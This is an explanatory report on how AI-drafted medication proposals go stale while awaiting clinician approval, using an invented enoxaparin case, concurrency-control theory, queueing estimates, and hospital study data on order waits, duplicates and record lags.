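# Stale medication proposals: what can change between an AI agent's proposed order and a clinician's approval

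## How an AI-proposed medication order waits for approval

A medication proposal is stale when the facts supporting it have changed since an AI agent read the patient's record and drafted the order. This becomes a problem when a clinician approves the order minutes, hours or days later without noticing the change. An order that was right for the patient when it was drafted can be wrong within a few hours.

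Clinicians in most hospitals write and sign orders in an electronic health record (EHR), software that also holds patients' results and notes. Many EHRs include clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or suggestions, including proposed orders. An AI agent does more of the work on its own. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, defines an agent as a system that "autonomously performs tasks by designing workflows with available tools". An ordering agent's tools mostly let it look things up in the record and write draft orders back into it. Outside software can do both through FHIR, the common data standard for reading and writing health records.

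Agents that draft medication orders already exist. Decision2Care, the research system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), uses hospital records to select drug categories, a regimen and doses. "Chart with Art", a product from the large EHR maker Epic, can query a patient's data and pre-fill order sets for the clinician, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide for hospital leaders. But there are few direct measurements of how long AI-drafted orders wait or how many go out of date. Most of the evidence comes from orders written by people or from other fields.

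### From reading to execution

An order passes through five moments, the first of which is when the agent reads the patient's record. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out that the relevant information is scattered across tables, free-text notes, medication lists and laboratory results, so the agent has to run several look-ups and combine the results. EHRAgent, a system covered in that review, writes and debugs its own code to do this. Clinicians are starting to get similar compilations for their own use, such as Epic's Ergo Visit, which summarizes a patient's information from the EHR and elsewhere for office visits, as Hughes reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026). The *basis* of an order is the set of facts it rests on, such as laboratory results, allergies, weight and current medicines, as the agent read them. The basis is a copy, and the record keeps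 changing after the agent has read it.

Next the agent drafts a *proposal*, a medication order that has no effect until a clinician approves it. In *CAREAgent* (2026), which describes another research system, a medication order consists of a drug name, dose, frequency, route, duration, priority and short rationale. One example is aspirin, one tablet by mouth once a day for seven days, because the patient has a coronary stent. FHIR has a code for orders in this state. HL7's *Medication request intent*, a page of the standard from the body that maintains it, defines a "proposal" as a suggestion made "without providing an authorization to act", whereas an "order" carries that authorization. The late-2026 working version, HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes* (2026), keeps the definition. (HL7's term also covers suggestions made by people. Here a proposal always comes from an AI agent.)

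The proposal then sits in a *review queue*, a list that clinicians work through when they have time. *Approval* is a clinician's recorded decision that a particular proposal may go ahead. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for explicit approval of every clinical order an agent places, though agents in other roles can have more freedom.

*Execution* is the moment the approved order takes effect in the record and passes to the pharmacy or nurse. In the NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, a draft prescription may need sign-off or verification and has not yet gone to the pharmacy. Execution happens before the patient receives the medication, so a pharmacist or nurse may still catch a bad order in between.

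The *wait* runs from when the agent reads the record to when the software executes the order. It includes the time the agent takes to draft the order, the time the order spends in the queue, and any time the software takes to put an approved order into effect. A change during drafting or execution matters just as much as one while the order is queued.

### Why proposals wait

An agent can draft an order in minutes at any hour, but the clinicians who can approve it may be in the middle of a procedure, on the phone about another patient, or asleep between shifts. A proposal that arrives at 03:00 may well wait until the day team starts.

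Stopping to review each proposal would also add to the many interruptions clinicians already face. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhuang et al., 2026) argues that fragmented digital systems and repetitive digital work take clinicians' attention, and proposes that an agent prepare packages of work for a clinician to review. The paper would limit the agent to low-risk tasks that follow a protocol, which presumably excludes a full treatment dose of a blood thinner. Still, the appeal of saving up work to review together applies to riskier orders too.

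Reviewing proposals in batches lengthens the wait for those at the end of the list. If a clinician spends two minutes on each of 30 proposals, she reaches the last one almost an hour after she starts, in addition to the time it had already waited. The chance that something has changed grows with the wait, and how fast it grows depends on the patient and the fact in question.

A doctor who orders a drug at the bedside has usually just checked the results herself and can see the pump if an infusion is running, though doctors also sign orders from memory of the morning's results. When an AI-proposed order waits in a queue, the agent reads the patient's data and a clinician signs, possibly hours later, and she may not have seen the patient that day. She has to judge both whether the order made sense given the facts and whether those facts still hold. A bedside doctor makes both judgements almost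 without noticing, because so little time passes between checking the results and signing.

### An invented example

The patient and the times below are fictional. The dosing rules are real.

Suppose a man weighing 80 kg is in hospital with a clot in a deep vein of the leg. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot, and the agent proposes enoxaparin, injected under the skin. The dose depends on kidney function, because patients with badly failing kidneys have more of the drug in their blood. Clinicians usually measure kidney function by creatinine clearance, an estimate in millilitres per minute of how fast the kidneys clear a waste product.

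| Time | Event | In the record | On the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 07:00 | Agent reads the record and proposes enoxaparin 80 mg every 12 hours | Clearance 45, no other anticoagulant | Clearance 45, no other anticoagulant |
| 10:30 | Laboratory posts a new result | Clearance 26, no other anticoagulant | Unchanged |
| 11:15 | Another clinician starts a heparin infusion | Clearance 26, heparin running | Unchanged |
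| 13:00 | A doctor approves the proposal and the order goes to the pharmacy | Clearance 26, heparin running | Unchanged |

Under the official US drug label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), the treatment dose for this patient is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, with 1.5 mg per kilogram once a day as an alternative for hospital patients. If clearance is below 30, the dose is 1 mg per kilogram once a day. Between 30 and 50, the dose stays the same, but clinicians should check the patient frequently for signs of bleeding. The proposal was therefore correct at 07:00, but at 13:00 the doctor approved 160 mg a day when the correct dose was 80 mg a day.

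Halving the dose would not have made the order appropriate, because the patient was also receiving heparin, another anticoagulant. Sanofi-Aventis advises stopping other anticoagulants before starting enoxaparin whenever possible, with close monitoring if a patient needs both. The clinician who started the heparin infusion at 11:15 did nothing wrong, and she may not have known about the waiting proposal because it was not yet an active order. Some products let whoever placed a proposed order withdraw it before acceptance, as in Oracle's *Address Proposed Orders*, but somebody has to realise that it should be withdrawn.

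If nobody catches the order after 13:00, the effect of the first injection will peak three to five hours after the nurse gives it. The antidote, protamine, neutralises at most about 60% of one of the drug's main effects on clotting, so it is better to find the error before execution.

### What can change during the wait

The 10:30 result is a change in the *clinical facts*. Kidney function is one of several facts that matter for enoxaparin. Sanofi-Aventis tells clinicians to stop the drug if the platelet count falls below 100,000 per cubic millimetre, and not to give it to patients with active major bleeding or a known allergy to heparin or pork products. While a proposal waits, the platelet count can fall, or a relative can mention an allergy that nobody had written down.

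The heparin infusion changed the *medicine list*. A less dramatic change would be a doctor prescribing ketorolac, a painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding. A colleague tired of waiting might also order enoxaparin by hand, and approving the proposal would then give the patient two courses of it.

Changes to the patient's *location or care plan* can make a proposed order wrong even if the patient's results and medicines stay the same. Suppose the anaesthetists decide at noon to place an epidural catheter, a thin tube near the spinal cord, that afternoon. Bleeding there can cause permanent paralysis, so Sanofi-Aventis advises waiting at least 24 hours after a treatment dose before placing or removing a catheter. It suggests considering twice that delay for patients with a clearance below 30. The once-daily regimen of 1.5 mg per kilogram is for hospital treatment, so a proposal for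 it would need rewriting if the patient went home before approval.

The *authority or policy* behind the order can also change. The patient might move to another team while the proposal stays in the queue of a doctor who is no longer responsible for him. The hospital might withdraw the agent's permission to propose anticoagulants, or adopt a new protocol for clots. (The kidney rule has been steady. CMS's *Enoxaparin*, a dosing table that the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid issued in October 2015, has the same once-daily dose below 30.) Changes in authority or policy may not appear in the patient's record, so software that compares the old record with the new one can miss them.

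### Stale, invalidated, or wrong from the start

A proposal is *stale* once its basis has changed, whether or not the change makes the order wrong. An *invalidated proposal* is a stale one that nobody should now carry out as written. If the 10:30 result had been 38 instead of 26, and nobody had started heparin, the proposal would still have been stale, but the doctor could reasonably have approved it because the label dose is the same at 38 as at 45.

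The difference between those two terms gives designers of safeguards a choice between two checks. A *version check* is a software test that blocks an action if the record behind it has changed at all. It would have stopped the order at a clearance of either 26 or 38. Depending on how much of the record it covers, it might also have stopped the order because a nurse corrected the patient's phone number. A *condition check* is a software test, run at execution, of whether the facts that make the order safe still hold. With the conditions "clearance at least 30" and "no other anticoagulant running", it would block the order at 26 and allow it at 38, provided nobody had started heparin. It would also allow the order on the afternoon of the epidural, unless someone had included a condition about planned spinal procedures.

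Other proposals are bad before they reach the queue. If the record had already held a clearance of 26 at 07:00 and the agent had used an older value, approving the proposal at 07:05 would have been no safer than approving it at 13:00. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes a patient with appendicitis and a listed allergy to cefaclor. The agent first selected metronidazole with ceftriaxone, an antibiotic from the same family as cefaclor. That may or may not have been acceptable for this patient, but the allergy was on file before the agent chose, so any error would have come from how the agent read the record or judged the risk, not from delay.

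An in-between case arises if the blood sample for the 10:30 result was drawn at 06:40. The patient's kidney function had then already worsened when the agent read 45 at 07:00, so the proposal was wrong for him from the start. It still makes sense to call the proposal stale, because the record did not yet contain a more accurate value.

### Why a stale proposal looks sound

At 13:00 the approving doctor sees a clot, a weight of 80 kg, a clearance of 45, no other anticoagulant, and enoxaparin 80 mg every 12 hours. She can check the arithmetic and look up the label, but she will find no mistake because the information in front of her is consistent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lists "action on stale data" among the ways agents fail and describes such actions as appropriate for "a patient who no longer exists".

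The same guide says that a person who approves an order in under five seconds is not really overseeing anything, and it recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning and giving them enough time to read it. This seems right for errors of reasoning, but it is much less clear that it helps with staleness. A full dose follows correctly from a clearance of 45, so a doctor who reads the reasoning slowly may become more convinced even if the clearance has since changed. To catch the change, she needs to go back to the record, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her.

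The format of a proposal may not prompt the doctor to recheck the record. The order format in *CAREAgent* has a field for the rationale but none for when the agent read the facts or what would cancel the order. Adding "record read at 07:00" would help somewhat, since a sick patient's condition can change a lot in six hours. But a time stamp gives only the age of the facts. The doctor would still have to open the laboratory results to find the new clearance and the active orders to find the heparin.

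## Theory: how proposals go out of date, and how often to expect it

Software engineers have long known the problem behind stale proposals as *time of check to time of use*. A program checks something, but the result is no longer true by the time the program acts on it. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a change between check and use that "invalidates the results of the check". In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights confirms that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. An attacker who swaps in a different file between the two steps can make the program alter one the user had no right to change. In a hospital, a patient's record can change between proposal and approval without an attacker, because laboratories and colleagues update it all day as part of their work.

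The same gap occurs whenever an AI agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually reviewed 66 office, travel and banking tasks and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. The gaps they timed averaged 1.7 seconds between one tool call and the next. The enoxaparin proposal had a six-hour gap, from the read at 07:00 to execution at 13:00.

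One standard remedy, locking the data from before the check until the action is complete, would be dangerous here because nobody could have recorded the heparin infusion while the proposal waited. The lock also would not have stopped the patient's kidneys from getting worse. Where nothing better is possible, MITRE recommends shortening the gap between check and action, but warns that this does not fix the problem.

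### Let the work go ahead, then check

*On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes how programs can share a database without locks. The method, *optimistic concurrency control*, has three phases. A program first reads the data it needs and makes its changes on a private copy. The database then compares what the program read with what other programs have written since it started. If nothing overlaps, the private copy becomes the official version. Otherwise, the database discards the work and the program starts again.

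The stages of a medication proposal match this fairly well. The agent reads the record and drafts an order, which works like the private copy, and execution makes it official. The enoxaparin order lacked the comparison between those steps. A doctor's approval can't replace that comparison, since she may be looking at the same outdated facts as the agent.

The timing of the comparison matters too. In the simplest version of the method, the check and the final write form a single step that other programs cannot interrupt. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires that, when agents make payments or issue insurance, no relevant change occur between the last check and the action. If the software rechecked the enoxaparin proposal when the doctor opened it at 12:58, the gap would shrink from six hours to two minutes, but another clinician could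 still start heparin in that time.

The method is called optimistic because it works well only when conflicts are rare. Kung and Robinson estimated that when two programs add entries to a large index at the same time, the chance that one forces the other to restart is below 0.07%. Restarting also takes a computer little time, whereas a rejected medication proposal uses up a clinician's time and leaves the patient without the drug until someone approves a new proposal.

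A database can keep only a limited history of recent writes, so a program that runs for longer than the history covers automatically fails the comparison. An expiry time on proposals would similarly reject any that wait too long. A program can also fail repeatedly because other programs keep changing what it reads, which computer scientists call *starvation*. Kung and Robinson's solution is to let the starving program lock the whole database and finish. For a patient whose results change every hour, the nearest equivalent is probably to take the order out of the queue and have a clinician review it as soon as the agent has reread the record.

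### Three tests at execution

The 1981 method checks only whether someone has overwritten what the program read. It cannot distinguish changes that matter to the dose from those that don't. Kung and Robinson mention that other approaches may be better when the system has information about what the data mean.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) defines three tests that software can run just before an agent's action takes effect. For a medication proposal, two are version checks, one on the whole patient record and one on the basis alone. The third is a condition check, which ignores version numbers.

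Suppose the agent read the patient's laboratory results, weight, allergies and medicine list, but not the schedule of procedures. The condition check again requires a clearance of at least 30 and no other anticoagulant running. Each row below shows a separate change that might happen before 13:00.

| Change during the wait | Version check, whole record | Version check, basis | Condition check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
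| Nurse corrects a phone number | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Clearance falls to 38 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Clearance falls to 26 | Block | Block | Block |
| Colleague starts heparin | Block | Block | Block |
| Laboratory posts 26 by mistake, then corrects it to 45 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Anaesthetists schedule an epidural for the afternoon | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Hospital bars the agent from proposing anticoagulants | Allow | Allow | Allow |

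Only the version check on the whole record stops the order before the epidural. Checking just the basis avoids the false alarm over the phone number, but the number of other false alarms depends on how the EHR groups its data. If a new potassium result creates a new version of the blood panel that also holds the creatinine, the check will block the order even though the dose didn't depend on potassium.

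The condition check gives the right answer in the first five rows and fails on the epidural. The check relies on a list of what an approval depends on, which someone has to write for every drug. Bhadane and colleagues describe the general problem that a stale approval gets through if such a list is missing an item.

None of the tests catches the hospital's change of policy, which is outside the patient's record. Bhadane and colleagues propose storing the facts, the policy and the approver's authority with each approval, and checking all three again before acting. In their example, an agent may approve a $4,800 insurance claim alone because it is under $5,000. When a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, the old approval lapses and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. The approval would stay lapsed even if the estimate went back to $4,800. Under that rule, the doctor would have to review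 the order again after the laboratory corrected its mistake, even though the order had been right from the start.

These tests also depend on the record being up to date. An order executed at 10:15, just before the laboratory posted the new clearance, would have passed all of them even if the patient's kidney function had already worsened.

### How the chance of a change grows with the wait

The simplest model assumes that changes to the basis arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. Divide a wait of *T* hours into *n* short pieces. The chance of no change in any one piece is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − rT/n) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), which leaves

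chance of at least one change = 1 − e^(−rT).

*Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, derives the same formula for a search engine's stored copies of web pages. The formula described real changes well on 270 websites over more than four months. Hospital records may change differently.

For example, if r = 0.02 per hour, or one change every 50 hours on average, the chance that a proposal is stale is 1% after 30 minutes and 11% after six hours. As long as the chance is small, doubling the wait roughly doubles it.

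If the facts behind a proposal change independently, their rates add up. If a kidney result changes at a rate of 0.01 per hour, a platelet count at 0.004 and a medicine list at 0.006, a proposal that relies on all three goes stale at a rate of 0.02 per hour. An agent that relies on more facts will therefore produce proposals that go stale sooner, though they may be better.

The formula also gives the share of proposals that each test would block, provided *r* counts only the changes that would trigger that test. If a patient's record changes once an hour on average, a version check on the whole record would block 39% of proposals after half an hour and nearly all of them after six hours, which makes it of little use for proposals that wait in a queue.

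### One reviewer and a queue

Waits depend on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose λ (lambda) proposals arrive per hour and one clinician can review μ (mu) per hour, with λ smaller than μ. The standard model of a single queue assumes that proposals arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the clinician takes proposals in order without stopping. Under those assumptions, the time from a proposal's arrival to the end of its review averages 1/(μ − λ) hours and follows an exponential distribution. A proposal therefore leaves the queue at a steady rate of μ − λ, just as changes to its basis arrive at a steady rate of *r*. The chance that a change comes first is

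r / (r + μ − λ).

With r = 0.02 and a clinician who can review 12 proposals an hour, or one every five minutes, the results are:

| Proposals arriving per hour | Average wait | Chance of a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1% |
| 11 | 1 hour | 2% |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 4% |
| 11.8 | 5 hours | 9% |

Going from 10 proposals an hour to 11.8 is 18% more work, but the average wait grows tenfold and the chance of a change ninefold. A hospital that plans its staffing so that reviewers are almost always busy will therefore get many more stale proposals than one that leaves them some slack. An agent makes this easy to get wrong because it can produce more proposals at almost no cost. (The formula leaves out the time the agent spends drafting and any delay after approval, so the true figures would be slightly higher.)

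### Rejected proposals come back

Blocking stale orders creates more work if the agent rereads the record and submits a new proposal. If a share *p* of proposals comes back, total arrivals rise from λ to λ/(1 − p), because some returning proposals go stale again. The queue is stable only if λ is less than μ(1 − p), where μ is the rate at which proposals can be reviewed. In an example from *Computer Systems Performance* (Mahmoud, 2004), new jobs arrive at half the rate the server can handle, and raising the share that returns from 10% to 40% increases the average number of jobs in the system from 1.25 to 5.

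With medication proposals, *p* is not fixed, because longer waits make more proposals stale. If a clinician can handle 12 proposals an hour and 11 new ones arrive each hour, a version check on the basis sends about 2% back to the queue. This raises arrivals to 11.2 an hour and the average wait from 60 minutes to 77. At 77 minutes, 2.5% come back, so the wait grows again, until it settles at about 89 minutes with 2.9% returning. Above roughly 11.06 new proposals an hour, the wait never settles. At 11.8, the first round of rejections alone would raise arrivals to almost 13 an hour, more than the clinician can handle.

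These figures are approximate. According to LibreTexts' *Jackson Networks*, the simple queue formula still holds when jobs return to the queue, as long as whether a job returns doesn't depend on how long it waited. That condition isn't met here, because stale proposals tend to be the ones that waited longest.

A rougher calculation avoids that assumption. If every proposal waits *T* hours, the clinician completes only μe^(−rT) usable orders an hour. With 10 new proposals an hour, that rate falls below the arrival rate once waits pass about nine hours, and the backlog then keeps growing even if arrivals stay at 10 an hour. If only one change in five actually made the order wrong, a condition check that caught exactly those changes would raise the limit to about 46 hours. Reducing false alarms would therefore save clinicians' time and help prevent this growth. Alternatively, the software could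 discard stale proposals before a clinician spends five minutes on them, then check again at execution for changes that occurred during the review.

### From a change to an injured patient

Most stale proposals will not hurt anyone. A stale proposal causes harm only if the change makes the order wrong, the reviewer misses the error, the pharmacist, nurse and any later software checks also miss it, and the dose harms the patient. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

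Suppose, using made-up values, that a change makes the order wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer misses 70% of the wrong orders, later checks miss half of the rest, and 10% of patients who get a wrong order are injured. With a 0.113 chance of a change during a six-hour wait, the chance of harm is 0.113 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 8 in 10,000 proposals. A hospital with 100 proposals a day would injure about 29 patients a year if every wait were six hours, and two or three if every wait were 30 minutes.

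Halving any one of the chances halves the harm, so the best place to intervene is wherever halving is easiest. But the chances are hard to estimate from separate studies. A pharmacist who normally catches half of wrong orders may catch far fewer of these if she works from the proposal, because she sees the same clearance of 45 that misled the doctor. If later checks missed 90% of these orders instead of 50%, the hospital would injure about 52 patients a year.

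### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Reviewers do not work around the clock, which makes proposals more likely to go stale. If one proposal arrives each hour and a clinician can review 12 an hour, the queue formula gives a 0.2% chance that the record changes before review. If the clinician goes through the queue only twice a day, 12 hours apart, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for copies refreshed at fixed intervals gives an average chance of 11%. A proposal that waits from 18:00 on Friday to 08:00 on Monday has a 71% chance of going stale if the record changes as often at weekends as during the week.

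Changes are also unevenly spread through the day. According to *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, about 30% of 3.58 million blood draws at 18 hospitals took place between 04:00 and 07:00. Blood is usually drawn this early so that results are ready for ward rounds three to four hours later (*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*). If changes to the basis followed the same pattern, with the same daily average of 0.02 per hour, a proposal waiting from 03:00 to 08:00 would have a 16% chance of going stale, compared with 10% at a constant rate. A better model would add up the rate hour by hour over the actual wait.

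Changes also come in clusters, which can make the model overestimate staleness instead. One blood sample can produce ten results at once. Counting them as ten separate changes would raise *r* from 0.02 to 0.2 and the six-hour figure from 11% to 70%, although the record would be updated no more often. In one real series of updates, described in slides from Texas A&M University, 8 downloads a day were enough to keep staleness at 20%, but the random-change model gave a figure of 95.

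The simple model's most serious error probably comes from sicker patients. Clinicians test them more often, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes, and outside the usual hours. Suppose the basis for a proposal changes at a rate of 0.11 per hour for one patient in ten and 0.01 for the other nine, which still averages 0.02. After six hours, about 10% of all proposals are stale, close to the simple model's 11%, but nearly half of the stale ones belong to the sickest tenth. Changes in those patients are also more likely to make an order wrong, and a wrong dose is more likely to injure them, so multiplying hospital-wide averages will understate the harm. Their proposals may also wait for more or less time than average. A reviewer who takes urgent orders first will shorten the wait, while a doctor busy at the bedside of a deteriorating patient may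 leave that patient's proposals until last.

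## Hospital studies and incident reports: how long orders wait and how records change

The queue calculations used invented waits and rates of change. Studies of orders written by people can replace some of those numbers with measurements. The most useful studies come from intensive care units in the US and general practices in England, and they provide better evidence on how records change than on how long orders wait. Their evidence on waits is indirect because they did not measure waits for AI-drafted orders or for the nearest human equivalents, such as prescription renewal requests, unsigned drafts and orders awaiting pharmacist verification.

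### Delays between an order and its effect

Doctors often order intravenous nutrition early in the day, knowing that the patient won't get the new bag until the afternoon or evening because the mixture takes time to prepare (Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues, 2019, *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*). If a doctor writes the order at 09:00 from the morning's blood results and a nurse starts the bag at 18:00, nine hours have passed. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 changes per hour, the chance of a change in that time is 16%. Unlike a proposal in a review queue, this order already has a doctor's signature.

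Outpatient infusion clinics can accept much older information. An order form from Munson Healthcare, a hospital group in Michigan, allows blood results up to 96 hours old for a potassium or magnesium infusion, though many patients presumably have fresher results. At 0.02 changes per hour, the basis for 85% of orders would have changed after 96 hours. Outpatients are usually more stable, and at one change a month the figure would be about 12%.

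A hospital could measure its own waits from the time stamps in its EHR, but it would have to choose them carefully. The record typically holds both the time a nurse gave a dose and the time the nurse recorded it, which can be far apart on a busy ward. Kirkendall and colleagues warn that confusing the two makes intervals look longer or shorter than they were. An AI proposal would also need a time stamp for when the agent read the record, since the wait starts then.

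It is harder to tell afterwards whether a proposal was stale, because the old facts may be gone. Kirkendall, Huth and colleagues (2020), in *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System*, studied intensive care orders at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina. The hospital's reporting database overwrote an order's original rate each time the rate changed. One order started at 5 units an hour and a clinician then lowered it to 4, but the database gave the original rate as 3, the value after the last change. Someone checking an old proposal against such a database could wrongly conclude that the proposal had matched the record when the agent made it, or that it hadn't. A hospital that wants to count stale proposals therefore needs to save the facts as the agent read them.

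### How often a patient's medicines change

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested an AI system that looks for problems in patients' prescriptions. They used the coded records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. In a preliminary analysis, they checked whether the records alone could show which patients had a problem. General practices code whether a medication review found any issues. Medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded "issues found" and 30.2% of those coded "none found".

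Those figures give a rate. If about 30% of patients have a change within 90 days, then 1 − e^(−90r) = 0.30, so *r* is about 0.004 per day, or 0.4% a day. Assuming that rate holds steady, the chance that a patient's medicines have changed is:

| Wait | Chance of a change |
| --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 0.1% |
| Friday 18:00 to Monday 08:00 | 1% |
| 1 week | 3% |
| 30 days | 11% |

This rate is about 120 times lower than 0.02 per hour, partly because these patients were at home and partly because the figure leaves out laboratory results, weight and allergies. A renewal of a long-standing prescription could probably wait over a weekend with little risk from changes to the medicine list. Waiting that long would have been riskier for the man with the clot, whose medicines changed within about four hours.

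The estimate is also crude because the three months began with a medication review, and doctors are more likely to change medicines just after looking at them. If two-thirds of the changes came in the first week, the rate would be 3.2% a day for that week and 0.16% a day for the rest of the three months, a twentyfold difference that the average does not show. An agent that drafts orders straight after a review would be working when changes are most frequent. The 30% also counts any change of medicine, and many of those would be irrelevant to a given proposal.

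Oddly, reviews with and without a recorded issue led to changes equally often. Normand and colleagues took this to mean that coded data alone can't reliably establish which patients had a problem. A condition check that relied on the "no issues found" code would be close to useless for predicting whether the medicines were about to change.

The same records give a rough idea of how often a version check on the whole record would block an order. Patients with any entries from their general practice had 1,010 coded events on average, and roughly half of all events dated from 2012 to 2022. That is about 50 a year per patient, or one a week. The record changes less often than that, because one visit or blood test can add several codes at once. If each visit added five codes, the record would still change about seven times as often as the medicines, so most blocks would be false alarms if the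 check was meant to catch new prescriptions.

### How often orders change in intensive care

Kirkendall and colleagues (2020) counted changes to orders for 11 high-risk drugs and fluids, most given as continuous infusions. They compared three kinds of intensive care unit at Wake Forest during 2018 with a newborn unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital.

| Intensive care unit | Orders | Changes to orders | Changes per order |
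| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake Forest, adults | 1,950 | 576 | 0.30 |
| Wake Forest, children | 1,964 | 934 | 0.48 |
| Wake Forest, newborns | 6,390 | 1,137 | 0.18 |
| Cincinnati, newborns | 12,603 | 4,386 | 0.35 |

The number of changes per order varies widely between drugs, which the averages don't show. Clinicians in Cincinnati changed each order for dopamine, which raises blood pressure, three times on average. Converting this to an hourly rate requires knowing how long each order lasted. If a dopamine order lasted two days, three changes would mean one every 16 hours, and a proposal that relied on the dopamine infusion rate would have a 31% chance of going stale within six hours. That is nearly three times the chance calculated from the illustrative rate.

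Dopamine orders at Wake Forest averaged only 0.9 changes each. Kirkendall and colleagues think that clinicians there tended to write a new order when they wanted a new rate, whereas those in Cincinnati edited the existing one, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the patients were more stable. A version check limited to the order the agent had read would work in Cincinnati but could miss the replacement order at Wake Forest.

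Wake Forest clinicians also wrote some orders as a range. An insulin order for 1 to 10 units an hour lets the nurse adjust the rate within those limits according to a protocol, so the patient's dose can rise tenfold without anyone changing the order. In one case, a clinician widened the range to 1 to 20 units about six hours after the original order. A version check on the order would detect the new range but none of the nurse's adjustments in between.

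Dose ranges also caused false alarms in MED.Safe, the study's software for comparing what clinicians ordered with what nurses recorded giving. The software treated the lowest number in a range as the intended dose and flagged higher doses as possible errors. It flagged 59% of insulin records in the Wake Forest newborn unit and 4% in Cincinnati, where the hospital required orders to give a single dose instead of a range. Software that checks AI proposals could have the same problem when a new hospital adopts it, and a reviewer who gets that many false alarms will soon stop reading them.

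### When the record lags behind the patient

At Wake Forest, a clinician gave a spoken instruction at the bedside to change an infusion to 4 units an hour. Staff changed the rate, and the new rate went straight into the medication administration record, the log of what nurses give, but nobody updated the order until 76 minutes later. The patient received the correct dose, but in the meantime the administration record showed the new rate and the order showed the old one. An agent that looked up the order during that time would have read the old rate, and a version check would have passed because the order had not changed.

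Kirkendall and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so 76 minutes isn't a typical lag. MED.Safe already allowed 30 minutes for spoken orders to appear in the record. At Wake Forest, extending this to 60 minutes changed the share of flagged records by less than 0.142% for every drug, which suggests that few spoken orders there appeared between 30 and 60 minutes late. The extension made more difference at other hospitals.

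Spoken orders are most common when a patient is getting worse quickly. A doctor treating a newborn whose blood pressure is falling may tell the nurse to turn up an infusion rather than leave the bedside to type the order. The record is therefore likely to be most out of date for the patients whose condition is changing fastest.

This lag limits what a check at execution can achieve. At 0.02 changes per hour, if every change took 76 minutes to reach the record, a check just before execution would still miss a change in 2.5% of cases. That is far below the 11% for a six-hour wait with no check, but waiting less or checking more often can't reduce the 2.5%. With a 30-minute lag, the figure is 1%. Most changes don't depend on a spoken order, but laboratory results have their own lags. For the enoxaparin patient, that lag could have been almost four hours.

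The record can also show a treatment that the patient hasn't received. An order for intravenous nutrition may become active as soon as the doctor signs it, hours before the bag arrives. Nurses also don't carry out every order. In a project to predict kidney injury, the Cincinnati team at first counted the drugs that doctors had ordered, and overestimated how many patients were at risk because some patients never received them. An agent that made the same mistake might hold back a useful drug because it interacts with one the patient never received.

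The infusion pump provides the best evidence of what a patient is receiving, but in a sample of 8,000 pump records from the newborn unit, only 68% had both a patient number and a drug name, according to Kirkendall and colleagues' 2019 paper. Software trying to confirm that no heparin was running could not easily match the other 32% to both a patient and a drug. The same paper estimates that 30% to 50% of the information useful for quality improvement exists only as free text. A nurse would understand an instruction to lower the rate "when the new bag arrives", but a condition check that covers only coded fields would miss it.

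### When two people order the same drug

While a proposed order waits, one of the likelier changes is that a colleague orders the drug by hand. Tosha Wetterneck, a hospital doctor and researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, led a 2011 study of a similar problem, duplication among ordinary orders. Her team studied two intensive care units in a 400-bed teaching hospital before and after it introduced computerised ordering, which included warnings about duplicates. Trained nurses searched charts, order reports, warnings and staff reports for errors. A doctor and a human factors engineer, a specialist in how people work with equipment, then judged each case.

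Duplicate-order errors rose from 48 in 4,147 patient-days before the change to 167 in 4,013 patient-days after it, or from 12 to 42 per 1,000 patient-days. At the later rate, the two units would have had nearly two duplicates a day with all 42 beds full.

Today's Hospitalist's *Fewer duplicate orders with CPOE* (2011), an interview with Wetterneck, reports that duplicate orders rose from 2.6% to 8.1% of all orders. These percentages are almost certainly shares of medication errors. If 167 duplicates were 8.1% of orders, doctors would have written about one order per patient every two days, far too few for intensive care. *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors* counted about 16 prescriptions per patient per day in another hospital's computerised unit.

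Part of the increase may come from better detection, since a computer can list duplicates that a nurse would have to hunt for on paper. The study also had no comparison hospital. Still, a real increase is plausible given Wetterneck's account of how the duplicates arose. With paper charts, one person wrote the order and everyone could see it. After the change, several people on ward rounds each had a computer, and any of them could order potassium for the patient. Different doctors sometimes placed the same order within minutes of each other.

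Other duplicates happened around shift changes. A doctor would order an electrolyte such as potassium based on the morning's blood results, and the doctor taking over would see the same results and order it again. Handoffs didn't usually cover who had already ordered what, and recent orders were on a different screen.

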